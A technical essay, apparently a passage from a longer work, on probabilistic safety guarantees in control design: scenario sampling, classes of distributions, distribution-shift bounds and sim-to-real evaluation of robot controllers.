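Willems was replying to Marco Campi, one of the developers of the scenario approach, who had defended random sampling in a 2010 article, *Why is resorting to fate wise?* Campi, Carè and colleagues make a similar case in the slides *Randomization in Systems and Control*. Worst-case design is often too hard to compute, so they propose relaxing the usual requirement that an algorithm's answer be correct in every situation. They call a randomized algorithm successful with probability p if, in every situation, its answer is correct with probability at least p.

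Some problems with no conventional solution can be solved under this weaker standard. One of their examples is finding an interval that contains an unknown parameter, using noisy measurements and no assumptions about the noise. No deterministic algorithm can certify that such an interval is reliable, but an engineer who chooses the test inputs at random can. The probabilities come from the engineer's own random choices, so the engineer needs no evidence about the world to justify them. Campi and colleagues contrast this kind of distribution, P, which exists only inside the algorithm, with a distribution Q that is meant to describe reality and may describe it badly.

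This defence works for β, which depends only on how the computer draws the scenarios, but not for ε. P determines how much each condition counts towards the share of failures that ε limits, so an artificial P makes that share artificial. A β of 10⁻¹⁰ does not help a user whose own system is in the 1% on which the noise compensator may fail.

Willems, in *Probability in Control?*, accepts that randomized algorithms are useful for tasks such as cryptography and computing integrals, but objects to probabilities that are supposed to describe a physical system. A probability can express a degree of belief, as when a sports commentator gives the Dutch team a 0.1 chance of winning the World Cup. It can also be a relative frequency, as when a vehicle registry reports that half of last year's cars sold for less than a certain price. Willems complains that control researchers seldom explain which they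 mean or where their numbers come from. If the probabilities are frequencies, something physical has to keep them stable, and Willems asks why a communication channel should corrupt a fixed proportion of bits. If they are beliefs, someone has to justify such detailed numbers.

Willems also disputes the implication in Campi's article that, if a design is not stable under all conditions, knowing it is stable with probability 0.1 is better than having no figure at all. Robust stability means stability for all values of the uncertain parameters, so Willems thinks randomization has little to offer an engineer who needs robust stability.

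Willems struggled to think of a convincing case in which a designer knows exactly how often each kind of system occurs but cannot measure the one being controlled. Mass production seems to be such a case. A company that makes a million valves can measure the springs in a few thousand of them, and giving every valve the same controller may be much cheaper than measuring each one. Weather is another, since nobody can measure next winter's storms while designing the controller. Willems's objection is stronger for a one-off system, such as a custom-designed chemical plant, because there is no population in which to count frequencies.

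### A certificate under benchmark conditions

Willems also offers a middle position, in which a guarantee is a certificate that a device works well under specified benchmark conditions. For example, an error-correcting code may be guaranteed to recover any message in which no more than a certain percentage of symbols is wrong. These conditions need not match actual use, and may not even be possible in the real world.

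A safety certificate can use a reference distribution in the way a car's official fuel consumption uses a standard driving cycle. Few owners drive that cycle, but buyers can use the figure to compare models. An engineer can certify that a braking system fails on at most 1% of draws when friction is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, without claiming that friction on real roads follows that distribution. As with uniform sampling for coverage, this 1% (ε) is not a failure rate in service.

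A benchmark can mislead even when it is used only to compare systems. Suppose braking system A fails only when friction is below 0.108, and system B only when it is between 0.5 and 0.516. A fails on 1% of the benchmark draws and B on 2%. But in a region where 5% of trips meet A's failure conditions and 1% meet B's, A fails five times as often as B. Worst-case margins can mislead in a similar way. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) describes two controllers. The first tolerates a wider range of uncertainty before any failure is possible, but the probabilities of failure suggest that the second may be more robust.

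Willems prefers methods in which the engineer chooses a criterion instead of making a claim about the world. The Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden signal from noisy measurements, is an example. Textbooks usually derive it by assuming that the noise is random with known statistics. The same formulas can be derived without assuming that the noise is random, by finding the smallest disturbance, measured by its total square, that would explain the measurements. Campi and colleagues do something similar when they allow P to express how important each operating condition is.

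### What "every value" leaves out

A worst-case bound needs no probabilities, but an engineer still has to choose the set of values it covers. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that for some problems a worst-case solution exists only if the engineer leaves feasible cases out of the set. The risk from those cases can be greater than the risk an engineer openly accepts with a probabilistic design.

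Suppose ten independent parameters follow normal distributions, and an engineer guarantees performance for all values within three standard deviations of nominal. Each parameter falls within its limits in 99.73% of systems, but all ten do so in only 97.3%, so the guarantee doesn't cover the other 2.7%. Some of those systems may work anyway, but a probabilistic design with ε = 1% would fail on at most 1% of all systems if P is accurate.

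Worst-case design can also reduce performance substantially. Garatti and Campi (2013), in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design*, consider it suitable for moderate uncertainty but too conservative when the uncertainty is large. Narrowing each of ten parameter ranges to 70% of its width to recover some performance would leave only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the original volume. In many problems, excluding a much smaller region would improve performance just as much. A region that stretches from one corner of a ten-dimensional box to its centre can take up less than 0.1% of the volume.

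Garatti and Campi attribute the popularity of worst-case methods partly to history. Robust control grew out of concern for stability, and its founders considered a probabilistic compromise on stability unacceptable. An engineer who agrees with the founders can still use probabilities for other requirements, or apply worst-case bounds to some conditions and treat the rest as random.

### A class of distributions instead of one

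Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, start with the same information as worst-case analysis, namely the limits of each parameter. They then add assumptions about the shape of the distribution, without choosing a particular one. Measure each parameter δᵢ as a deviation from its nominal value, so that it lies between −rᵢ and rᵢ. Their class, F, contains every distribution in which the parameters are independent and each has a density fᵢ that satisfies

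fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(−x), and fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) whenever |x| ≤ |y|.

In words, deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and large deviations are no more likely than small ones.

The assumptions come from manufacturing. Lagoa and Barmish give the example of a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads and limits of 30 and 70. If the factory aims for 50 and misses equally often in both directions, values near 50 should be at least as common as values near the limits. The class F includes the uniform distribution, triangular distributions that peak at the nominal value, bell curves cut off at the limits, and the extreme case in which every part has exactly the nominal value. Bai and colleagues describe the densities in this class as "nondecreasing", which must be a misprint, because the class would then include distributions that concentrate near the limits, and the results below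 would be false.

The aim is to find the highest violation probability V_P of any distribution P in F. If F contained every distribution, this maximum would be 1 if the controller failed under even one condition, because some P would put all its probability on that condition, and the result would be no different from a worst-case bound. If F contained only one distribution, the maximum would be the ordinary V_P.

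### Why uniform distributions are enough

F contains infinitely many distributions, but under the truncation principle, it is enough to examine uniform distributions on centred boxes to find the highest V_P in F. In such a box, each parameter varies between −tᵢ and tᵢ, where tᵢ is at most rᵢ and may be zero.

To see why, we can cut the area under one parameter's density curve into thin horizontal slices. Because the curve is symmetric and never rises as we move away from the centre, each slice spans an interval centred on the nominal value. We can therefore sample a value by picking a slice with probability proportional to its area, then picking a point uniformly from that slice's interval. For example, with a triangular density between −r and r, the first step picks a half-width t with density 2t/r².

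With several independent parameters, the first step picks a half-width for each, and together these define a box. The second step picks a point uniformly from the box. Write V(t) for the violation probability under uniform sampling from the box with half-widths t = (t₁, …, tₙ). Then

V_P = E[V(t)],

where the average is over the random boxes. An average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it, so at least one box has a V(t) as high as V_P. The uniform distribution on that box also belongs to F, so the search for the worst distribution reduces to a search for the worst box.

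Under the uniformity principle, the worst box is the full one, with every tᵢ equal to rᵢ, when the good set (the conditions under which the controller meets its requirement) is convex and symmetric. Convex means that a blend of any two good conditions is good, and symmetric means that if δ is good, so is −δ. With one parameter, such a set is an interval from −a to a. Uniform sampling between −t and t succeeds with probability a/t once t exceeds a, so widening the range further makes failure more likely. With more parameters, cross-sections of the good set are largest through the centre and shrink towards the edges. Widening one parameter's range gives more probability to the smaller cross-sections, so the chance of success cannot rise.

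Lagoa and Barmish describe another property that leads to the same conclusion. They call a good set unirectangular if, for every good condition, the whole box between that condition and the nominal one is also good. In such a set, moving any parameter back towards its nominal value never turns a success into a failure. Shrinking the sampling box moves every sample in this way, so no smaller box gives a lower probability of success than the full one.

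The spring with stiffness between 0.2 and 0.8 has this property. It meets its requirement when the stiffness is at least 0.25, so moving the stiffness towards the nominal 0.5 never causes a violation. The 8.3% violation probability under uniform sampling is therefore the highest in F. It is an upper bound for the precise factory, the imprecise one, and any other whose springs satisfy the assumptions.

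When either property holds, a class-wide guarantee takes no more testing than an ordinary one. If a controller passes 1,375 scenarios drawn uniformly from the full box, we can say with confidence 1−10⁻⁶ that V_P is at most 1% for every P in F. This supports the common advice to use the uniform distribution when in doubt, but only if at least one of the properties holds.

### A polynomial with twelve uncertain coefficients

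Lagoa and Barmish apply these ideas to a system whose stability depends on the polynomial

(s + 1)¹²(s² + 0.002s + 1) + δ₁ + δ₂s + … + δ₁₂s¹¹,

where each δᵢ lies between −r and r. The system is stable if every root has a negative real part. Without uncertainty, two of the roots have a real part of only −0.001, so small changes in the coefficients could make the system unstable.

Kharitonov's theorem reduces the worst-case question to checking four polynomials with coefficients at their limits. It guarantees stability for every permitted set of coefficients if r is below 0.021. Lagoa and Barmish set r = 0.03, which makes the box of permitted coefficients about 72 times larger in volume. Of 100,000 uniform samples from this box, about 99.95% were stable.

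This result concerns the uniform distribution alone. To cover the whole class, Lagoa and Barmish first replaced stability with a stricter requirement whose good set is convex and symmetric. Using uniform sampling, they estimated that the system meets this requirement with probability 0.9969. That estimate is therefore a lower limit on the probability of stability for every distribution in F. They then obtained a tighter limit by drawing 100,000 samples and counting each as a success only if the entire box between it and the nominal point was stable, which they checked with Kharitonov's theorem. The points that pass this test form a unirectangular set inside the good set, so the uniform distribution again gives the lowest probability.

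| Method, with r = 0.03 | Distributions covered | Estimated share of unstable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | The uniform distribution | 0.049% |
| Stricter convex requirement | All of F | At most 0.31% |
| Checking a box for each sample | All of F | At most 0.064% |

The uniform distribution belongs to F, so the worst distribution in F has a failure rate at least as high. Apart from sampling error, that worst-case rate therefore lies between about 0.049% and 0.064%. In this example, extending the claim from one distribution to the whole class weakens it very little.

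An equation-solving problem with 15 uncertain coefficients gave a similar result. The solution was guaranteed to meet its accuracy requirement only if the coefficients varied by less than 0.0112, but when they could vary by up to 0.018, the risk of missing the requirement was still only about 0.01% for any distribution in F.

### A circuit in which uniform sampling is too optimistic

If the good set has neither property, a smaller box may be worse than the full one. *Probabilistic robustness* (Zhang, Lagoa and Barmish, 1998) set out to show that this can happen in physical systems as well as in theory. Lagoa and Barmish report a case in an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors, where the output must stay within 96.3 volts after a sudden change in the input.

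With both capacitances drawn uniformly from their full ranges, the circuit met the requirement with probability 0.691. This probability was then estimated from 100,000 samples for different combinations of the ranges' half-widths. It was lowest, at 0.486, when the capacitances could deviate from their nominal values by only 0.17 and 0.275 microfarads. An engineer who sampled the full ranges would therefore expect 31% of circuits to fail, but 51% could fail if a more precise factory made them.

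A simpler example shows how greater manufacturing precision can raise the probability of failure. Suppose a single parameter varies between −1 and 1, and the controller fails whenever the parameter deviates from zero, its nominal value, by between 0.1 and 0.3 in either direction. Uniform sampling over the full range gives a failure probability of 20%. If the factory keeps deviations within 0.3, uniform sampling over the narrower range gives 67%, because most of the parts that worked had deviations above 0.3. Testing over the widest permitted range is therefore not always the most cautious choice, even when every distribution in the class centres on the nominal value.

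The same problem can affect averages. Lagoa and Barmish study a network of nine resistors and look for the distribution in F that gives the highest average ratio of output to input voltage. According to the theory, that distribution fixes three resistors at their nominal values, even though their resistances may vary by up to 80%, and samples the other six uniformly. The average is then 0.186, compared with 0.155 when all nine are sampled uniformly. The ratio rises with each of the three resistances, but more and more slowly, so a decrease lowers it by more than an equal increase raises it. Varying these resistors therefore lowers the average, and an engineer who followed the usual practice would underestimate the maximum.

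### Where the assumptions fail

Finding the worst box is practical for two capacitors, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of parameters. If an engineer tries ten half-widths for each parameter, two parameters give 100 boxes and ten give 10 billion, and each box needs its own set of samples. Lagoa and Barmish acknowledge that such a grid search is not feasible when there are many parameters.

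If the good set is convex but not symmetric, they can avoid the search by counting a condition as good only if its mirror image is also good. This gives a limit on the failure rate for the whole class, which may be too high but is at most twice the true maximum. For a row of four blocks with eight uncertain springs and dampers, they used this method to show that the highest failure rate in F is between about 0.5% and 1%. Bai and colleagues object, however, that the good set in a control problem is generally not convex and symmetric. The box-checking method used for the polynomial doesn't require either property, but it needs an algorithm that can verify a whole box of conditions at once, and few simulators of cars or robots include one.

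Independence is a reasonable assumption for two capacitors from different factories, but not for weather and traffic. Suppose we scale each to range from −1 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and a car fails whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. If the two are independent, the failure rate is at most 3.1% across all distributions in F. If heavy rain always brings heavy traffic, so that the two values are equal and uniform between −1 and 1, the rate is 12.5%. Each variable on its own still satisfies the symmetry and shape assumptions, so checking the variables separately would not reveal the dependence.

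Lagoa and Barmish also treat a class of dependent parameters whose density depends only on the overall size of the deviation and never increases with it. The search is then over a single half-width, however many parameters there are. The uniform distribution over the full range is the worst if shrinking all deviations by the same factor never causes a failure. But this class assumes that every direction of deviation is equally likely. Rain with heavy traffic would have to be as common as rain with light traffic, which is false in the driving example.

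The symmetry assumption also depends on the choice of variables. The nominal spring has a stiffness of 0.5 and thus a compliance (1 divided by stiffness) of 2, but the middle of the compliance range is 3.125. An engineer who assumed compliance varies symmetrically about that middle value would get a class-wide limit of 26.7% instead of 8.3%. Some conditions are not symmetric in any natural variable; for example, rainfall is often zero and never negative, and tyre tread only wears down.

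Even a manufacturing process may not centre on the nominal value. If someone sets a machine incorrectly and every spring has a stiffness of 0.22, all of them violate the requirement, and the 8.3% limit does not apply. Willems's question about where the numbers come from therefore applies to the class F as well. It is easier to answer there, because the engineer needs evidence only for independence and a general shape, but a guarantee for all of F still depends on that evidence.

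Lagoa later weakened the symmetry assumption. *Probabilistic enhancement of classical robustness margins* gives a version of the truncation principle for a class of single-peaked distributions that need not be symmetric. A companion paper of the same title proves that if the good set is convex, it is enough to check a finite number of distributions.

More recent work on distributionally robust methods often defines the class from data instead of shape. The class is a ball, the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the distribution of recorded conditions, and the bound must hold for every distribution in it. A larger ball protects against larger errors in the data but gives a weaker bound, and the engineer still has to justify the ball's size.

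## Whether a bound under the sampling distribution holds in deployment

P will usually differ from Q, however an engineer chooses it. The simulator's ranges may be wider than anything in service, a traffic count may be out of date, or the company may have moved to another city. A bound on V_P limits V_Q only if we can also bound the difference between P and Q. Testing in a simulator adds a separate problem, because a simulated rainy night may not affect the controller in the same way as a real one, and this is harder to handle than a difference in how often conditions occur.

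### Four inequalities

Write p and q for the densities of P and Q, and w(δ) = q(δ)/p(δ) for the density ratio, which measures how many times more likely a condition is under Q than under P. Let B be the bad set and 1_B a function that equals 1 for conditions in B and 0 elsewhere. If P gives some density to every condition that can occur under Q, then

V_Q = E_P[w · 1_B].

In words, we can calculate the failure rate in deployment by averaging over P, provided we count each failure w times.

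The simplest bound follows by replacing w with its largest value, κ:

V_Q ≤ κ V_P.

This is the rule that linked friction to stopping distance. It can't be improved if only κ is known, because all the failures might lie where w is largest.

Another bound uses the total variation distance, TV = ½∫|p − q|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of conditions. The bad set is one such set, so

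V_Q ≤ V_P + TV.

The χ² divergence measures how much the density ratio varies: χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] = E_P[w²] − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

V_Q ≤ √(E_P[w²] · E_P[1_B]) = √(V_P(1 + χ²)).

Applying the same step to w − 1 gives a tighter version, V_Q ≤ V_P + √(χ² V_P(1 − V_P)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of ln w under Q. Grouping the conditions into good and bad can't increase it, so

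V_Q ln(V_Q/V_P) + (1 − V_Q) ln((1 − V_Q)/(1 − V_P)) ≤ KL,

and the bound is the largest V_Q that satisfies this. A looser version is easier to read: V_Q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/V_P). Since V_P appears only inside a logarithm, making it ten times smaller may barely lower the limit on V_Q.

None of these steps involves chance, so confidence 1−β in the bound on V_P carries over to the bound on V_Q.

The taxi analyst who treated rain and darkness as independent provides a test, with a V_P of 0.62% and a V_Q of 0.96%.

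| Measure of difference | Value | Resulting limit on V_Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, κ | 1.54 | 0.96% |
| χ², tighter version | 0.014 | 1.6% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.0067 | 1.7% |
| Total variation | 0.034 | 4.0% |
| χ², simple version | 0.014 | 8.0% |

The density-ratio bound is exact here because all the failures occur on rainy nights, where the ratio is largest. Total variation gives a tighter bound when a small share of trips are of a kind that P almost never includes. Suppose 0.5% of next year's trips will use a new tunnel that appears in only one in a million scenarios under P. Then κ is 5,000, which makes the density-ratio bound useless, but total variation adds only half a percentage point.

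Researchers often apply such inequalities to conformal prediction, a relative of the zero-failure test that bounds a numerical score instead of counting failures. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the basic method. For example, the 95th smallest of 99 recorded scores is a bound that a new score will fall within with 95% probability. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) proves that if the new case comes from a distribution within total variation ρ of the old one, the probability of success falls by at most ρ. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same correction for safe planning.

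### Conditions that P leaves out

None of the four bounds helps with conditions that P excludes. Suppose P contains no snow, and snow falls on 5% of real trips. The density ratio then has a zero denominator, so κ, χ² and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are all infinite. Total variation remains finite, but it is at least 0.05, so the limit on V_Q cannot fall below 5%, which we could have obtained by assuming that the car fails on every snowy trip. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024), which considers calibration data from a simulator, avoids the problem by assuming that deployment produces nothing that has zero probability in the simulator.

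As with a ball of distributions, the engineer also has to justify a limit on the distance between P and Q, and that limit is a guess if nobody has measured Q. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) gives two common forms, a limit on the density ratio and a limit on a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler or χ². *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes that only such a limit is known about the test distribution.

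*Conformal Predictive Programming* compares scores instead of conditions. This can help because the divergence between the scores is never greater than the divergence between the conditions. For example, two very different sets of roads may produce similar stopping distances. However, estimating the divergence between the scores requires scores from deployment.

### The cost of testing too widely

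Suppose an engineer tests a warehouse robot in a simulator that draws floor friction, payload, battery voltage and sensor delay uniformly from four wide ranges. In the warehouse where the robot will work, each varies uniformly over only a fifth of its range. The warehouse conditions fill (1/5)⁴ = 1/625 of the simulated volume, so κ = 625 and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1 − 1/625 ≈ 0.998.

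To claim that V_Q is at most 1% using the density-ratio bound, the engineer needs to show that V_P ≤ 0.01/625 = 1.6×10⁻⁵. With β = 10⁻⁶, this takes about 863,000 tests without a failure. If the scenarios were drawn from Q itself, 1,375 tests without a failure would be enough.

The other bounds do worse. Total variation alone exceeds 1%, so no number of tests is enough. Here 1 + χ² is also 625, and the simple χ² bound requires V_P ≤ (0.01/25)² = 1.6×10⁻⁷, which takes about 86 million tests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only ln 625 = 6.44, but its bound would require V_P to be about 10⁻²⁸². *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) argues against total variation with an example in which P is uniform from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to ½. The total variation is ½, but the error rate can at most double.

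The cost grows quickly with the number of parameters.

| Parameters, each using a fifth of its range | κ | Failure-free tests for V_Q ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (P equals Q) | 1 | 1,375 |
| 1 | 5 | 6,901 |
| 2 | 25 | 34,532 |
| 4 | 625 | about 863,000 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 13.5 billion |

Of the 863,000 tests with four parameters, about 1,382 fall inside the warehouse's own ranges, almost exactly the number that a direct test would need. Looseness in the inequality therefore accounts for very few of the extra tests. The total is so large because the other 99.8% of the tests check conditions that this warehouse never produces.

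Those tests do support the 1% claim for every Q whose density is at most 625 times that of P, which includes any other warehouse that uses a fifth of each range. If an engineer tested only the ranges expected in one warehouse, and the floor turned out to be more slippery than expected on 10% of jobs, the guarantee would not cover those jobs because they would lie outside the tested ranges. Wide ranges are less likely to leave out conditions that occur in use, but they weaken the bound for any particular warehouse.

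The engineer can reduce the conflict by drawing half the scenarios from the best estimate of Q and half from the wide ranges. If the estimate is right, κ is just under 2, and about 2,750 tests are enough for the 1% claim. If the estimate is wrong but the true Q still covers a fifth of each wide range, κ is at most 1,250. In either case, κ is at most twice what it would be if every scenario came from the better of the two distributions, and any condition within the wide ranges can still be drawn.

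### Reweighting scenarios that already exist

An engineer who learns Q after the tests have finished may not need to repeat them. The identity V_Q = E_P[w · 1_B] suggests the estimate

V̂_Q = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · 1_B(δᵢ),

which adds up the weights of the failed scenarios and divides by the total number of scenarios. The estimate is correct on average, however much P and Q differ, as long as P covers every condition in Q. Its variance is

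(1/N)(E_P[w² · 1_B] − V_Q²),

so a few failures with large weights can make it very unreliable.

A common summary of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is roughly N/(1 + χ²). In the warehouse example, 863,000 scenarios have an effective sample size of about 1,382. But the effective sample size is calculated from all the weights, whereas the variance of V̂_Q depends only on the weights of failures. The taxi analyst would need 54% more scenarios than someone who had sampled from Q, because every failure has a weight of 1.54, yet the effective sample size implies a loss of only 1.4%.

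The effective sample size can also understate the precision of an estimate. If a tester gives each of the four combinations of rain and darkness an equal share of the scenarios, the effective sample size is only about half of N. Yet estimating V_Q this way takes about 5.4 times fewer scenarios than sampling from Q, because the tester sees many more rainy nights and gives each failure a weight of only 0.19. This gain depends on the failures occurring on rainy nights, which the tester could not have known in advance.

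If no scenario fails, the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are, so it cannot replace a bound. The engineer can instead keep each scenario with probability w/κ, without looking at whether the controller passed. The kept scenarios are independent draws from Q, so the ordinary zero-failure test applies to them. On average, N/κ scenarios remain, or 1,382 for the warehouse engineer.

General-purpose bounds can require many more samples than the zero-failure test when the data are reweighted. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) studies how to choose a threshold from a list of candidates so that the average loss stays below a target. With 10,000 samples, 100 candidates, losses between 0 and 1 and no change in distribution, the average loss can exceed the target by at most 0.018. If the data need reweighting, the main term of this limit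 grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, W. With W = 5 that term is 0.089, and bringing it back to 0.018 takes 25 times as many samples. The zero-failure test needs only about five times as many when κ is 5. Part of the difference comes from the paper's inequality, which depends on the largest possible weighted loss and not on how much the losses usually vary.

Capping the largest weights makes an estimate less variable but generally biases it. The weights may also be wrong. Aldirawi and colleagues show that the resulting error in the average loss is at most the average error in the weights multiplied by the largest possible loss. For a failure rate, the largest possible loss is 1, so an average weight error of 0.01 could shift the estimate by one percentage point, as much as the 1% the engineer wants to certify.

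Reweighting works only for differences that someone can observe. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) distinguishes between changes in the inputs, which we can often estimate from recorded data, and changes in the outcome for a given input, which we cannot identify from the inputs alone. A taxi company can count rainy nights and correct their share of the simulated tests. But it can't tell from the count whether real rain affects the cameras more than simulated rain does, and if it does, no choice of weights can correct for the difference.

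### When no simulator setting matches reality

One way to allow for an imperfect simulator is to record how narrowly the controller passed each test. Suppose the real value of f, which is positive when the controller breaks its requirement, exceeds the simulated one by more than a margin m on at most a share ρ of conditions drawn from Q. Then the real failure rate is at most

Q{δ : f(x, δ) > −m} + ρ,

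where f is the simulated value. If a car stops at least two metres short of the obstacle in all but 0.1% of simulated tests, and real stopping distances are more than two metres longer than simulated ones on at most 0.5% of trips, the real failure rate is at most 0.6%. This reasoning is close to the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which *Conformal Predictive Programming* and *When Environments Shift* mention as an alternative to the divergences. It tolerates a small change in most scores and a large change in a few, even if the simulator could never have produced the new values. But the engineer needs real measurements to justify m and ρ.

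Randomizing the simulator does not remove the need for a margin. As and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two final states. In the productive state, the robot earns a reward of 1 and incurs a safety cost of 1 at every later step. In the idle state, both are 0. The probabilities of reaching the productive state are as follows, where η can be any positive number up to ¼.

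| | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ½ + η | ½ + 2η |
| Action 2 | ½ | ½ + η |

The safety budget equals the expected cost of action 1 in the simulators. Training therefore chooses action 1, which has the highest reward within the budget, but its expected cost on the real robot exceeds the budget, however small η is. Choosing a different mixture of simulators can't help, because they all contain the same error.

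The excess also shrinks with η. If each step's costs count 99% as much as the previous step's and η = 0.01, the budget is 50.49 and the real cost of action 1 is 51.48, an excess of 2%. The example proves that a policy that uses its entire budget in a nearly accurate simulator can exceed that budget in reality, but it doesn't show that the violation would be large.

As and colleagues then calculate how much margin is enough. If γ is the factor by which costs count for less at each step, they show that

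real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average error.

Here L is the largest change in future cost per unit change in the robot's state. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance we would have to move the simulator's predicted next states to match the real ones. In the example above, the correction is 0.99, the amount by which action 1 exceeds the budget.

Calculating the error requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR, the training method from As and colleagues, uses a substitute. At each step, several simulators with different random parameters predict the next state. The method multiplies the variance of these predictions by a constant λ and adds the result to the safety cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where their predictions diverge. The safety proof requires this penalty to be at least as large as the true correction. As and colleagues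 show that a suitable λ achieves this if the real system is close to the average of the simulators and the predictions always vary by some minimum amount.

SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. The Go1 completed every trial without falling when trained with SPiDR, but only about 12% of trials with RAMU, another robust training method, run with its default settings. On the race car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the ordinary policies drove too fast and overshot the target. In the three simulated tasks where the number of predictions per step was varied, eight were enough to keep the policies within the limit, with little extra training time.

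Disagreement between simulators is a good warning sign when they differ in the parameter that matters. If they all leave out the same effect, such as play in the gears, they may all make the same wrong prediction. SPiDR did stay within the limit in one simulated race-car test where the training simulator lacked some effects present in the test simulator, while all the other methods broke it. The real trials are too few to establish a low failure rate. The walking robot had ten trials per policy, and even ten successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that a policy fails less than 26% of the time.

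### Measuring the gap between a model and a simulator

A different approach is to measure the error at many points and design a controller that tolerates it. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator. For each robot state and control input, a simulation-gap function bounds the difference between their predictions of the next state. An engineer can then design a controller for the simple model as if an unknown disturbance of up to that size acted on it at every step.

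To find the function, they run the model and the simulator from a dense set of states and inputs, and train a neural network whose output stays above every observed difference. They add an allowance for the points in between, based on how quickly the functions can change. This allowance can be large. For a wheeled robot that moves at most 0.3 units per step in each direction, the limit at the sampled points was 0.11, and their formula adds an allowance of about 0.2.

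In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend the idea to simulators with random noise. They run the simulator 1,000 times from each sampled state and input, average the results, and solve a scenario program for the smallest function that bounds the differences between these averages and the model. They add an allowance for the limited number of runs.

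The method was tested on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on a gap function that ignored the noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The theory guarantees, with 95.95% confidence, that the robot's average path avoids the obstacles. This is a weak form of safety because an average path can run down the middle of a corridor while individual runs hit the walls on both sides.

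The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The limit on the position error is about 0.112 per step, but the robot can move only 0.01 per step, so no controller could keep it on course against a disturbance that large. Covering all the robot's states at the stated spacing would take at least 4.9 million points. With 441 inputs and 1,000 repetitions, that is over two trillion simulator steps, an implausible number for the reported 8.7 hours on one desktop computer. The collision counts are reasonable evidence that allowing for noise helps, but the 95.95% figure needs checking.

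Even a correct certificate of this kind would apply only to the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely resembles reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. The method could in principle use a real robot instead of the simulator, but the engineer would have to place the robot in each state many times.

### Correcting simulations with a few real trials

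With a limited number of real trials, engineers can estimate the average error of a simulator instead of limiting its error everywhere. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They draw environments from the distribution of interest, recreate all of them in a simulator, and run the real robot in a random subset. In a simple version of their estimate,

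real performance ≈ average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the last average covers only the environments with both kinds of trial. If a robot averages 0.62 over 700 simulations, and its real scores are on average 0.10 below the paired simulated ones, the estimate is 0.52.

The simulator can be badly biased without making the confidence interval invalid, because the real trials measure the bias. How much the simulations help depends on how well they predict individual real results. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real scores. Even an unlimited number of simulations therefore helps only if r is above ½. With r = 0.72, the variance of the difference is 56% of the variance of the real scores, and with r = −0.05 it is more than double.

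The same pattern appeared in experiments where a robot arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them down in the right place, with partial credit for a successful grasp. For a policy trained only on a tomato, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval had an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Achieving the same width without simulations would have taken over 25% more real trials. For a more general policy with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues removed the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05, and none of their methods improved on real trials alone.

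SureSim corrects for errors in the simulator but not in the choice of environments. Its guarantee requires the extra simulations to come from the same distribution as the real trials. Badithela and colleagues had only about 120 real objects, so they took the objects for the extra simulations from online libraries and filtered out those that had no real counterpart. The confidence intervals are therefore reliable only to the extent that the two collections match.

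The savings also concern average performance and may disappear for rare failures. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the share of conditions in which the simulation passes and the real system fails. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 1%, an engineer needs 299 paired trials in which this never happens. But 299 real trials without a failure would show directly, with the same confidence, that the real failure rate is at most 1%. If neither the robot nor the simulation ever fails, the pairs provide no evidence that the simulator can predict a failure.

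### Reusing evidence after a change of domain

A company that moves a tested vehicle to a new operational domain has evidence about the vehicle's safety, but that evidence comes from a different distribution of operating conditions. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often either reuse all of this evidence or discard it. The paper proposes an intermediate approach for cases where there is good reason to think that the new domain is no more dangerous than the old one.

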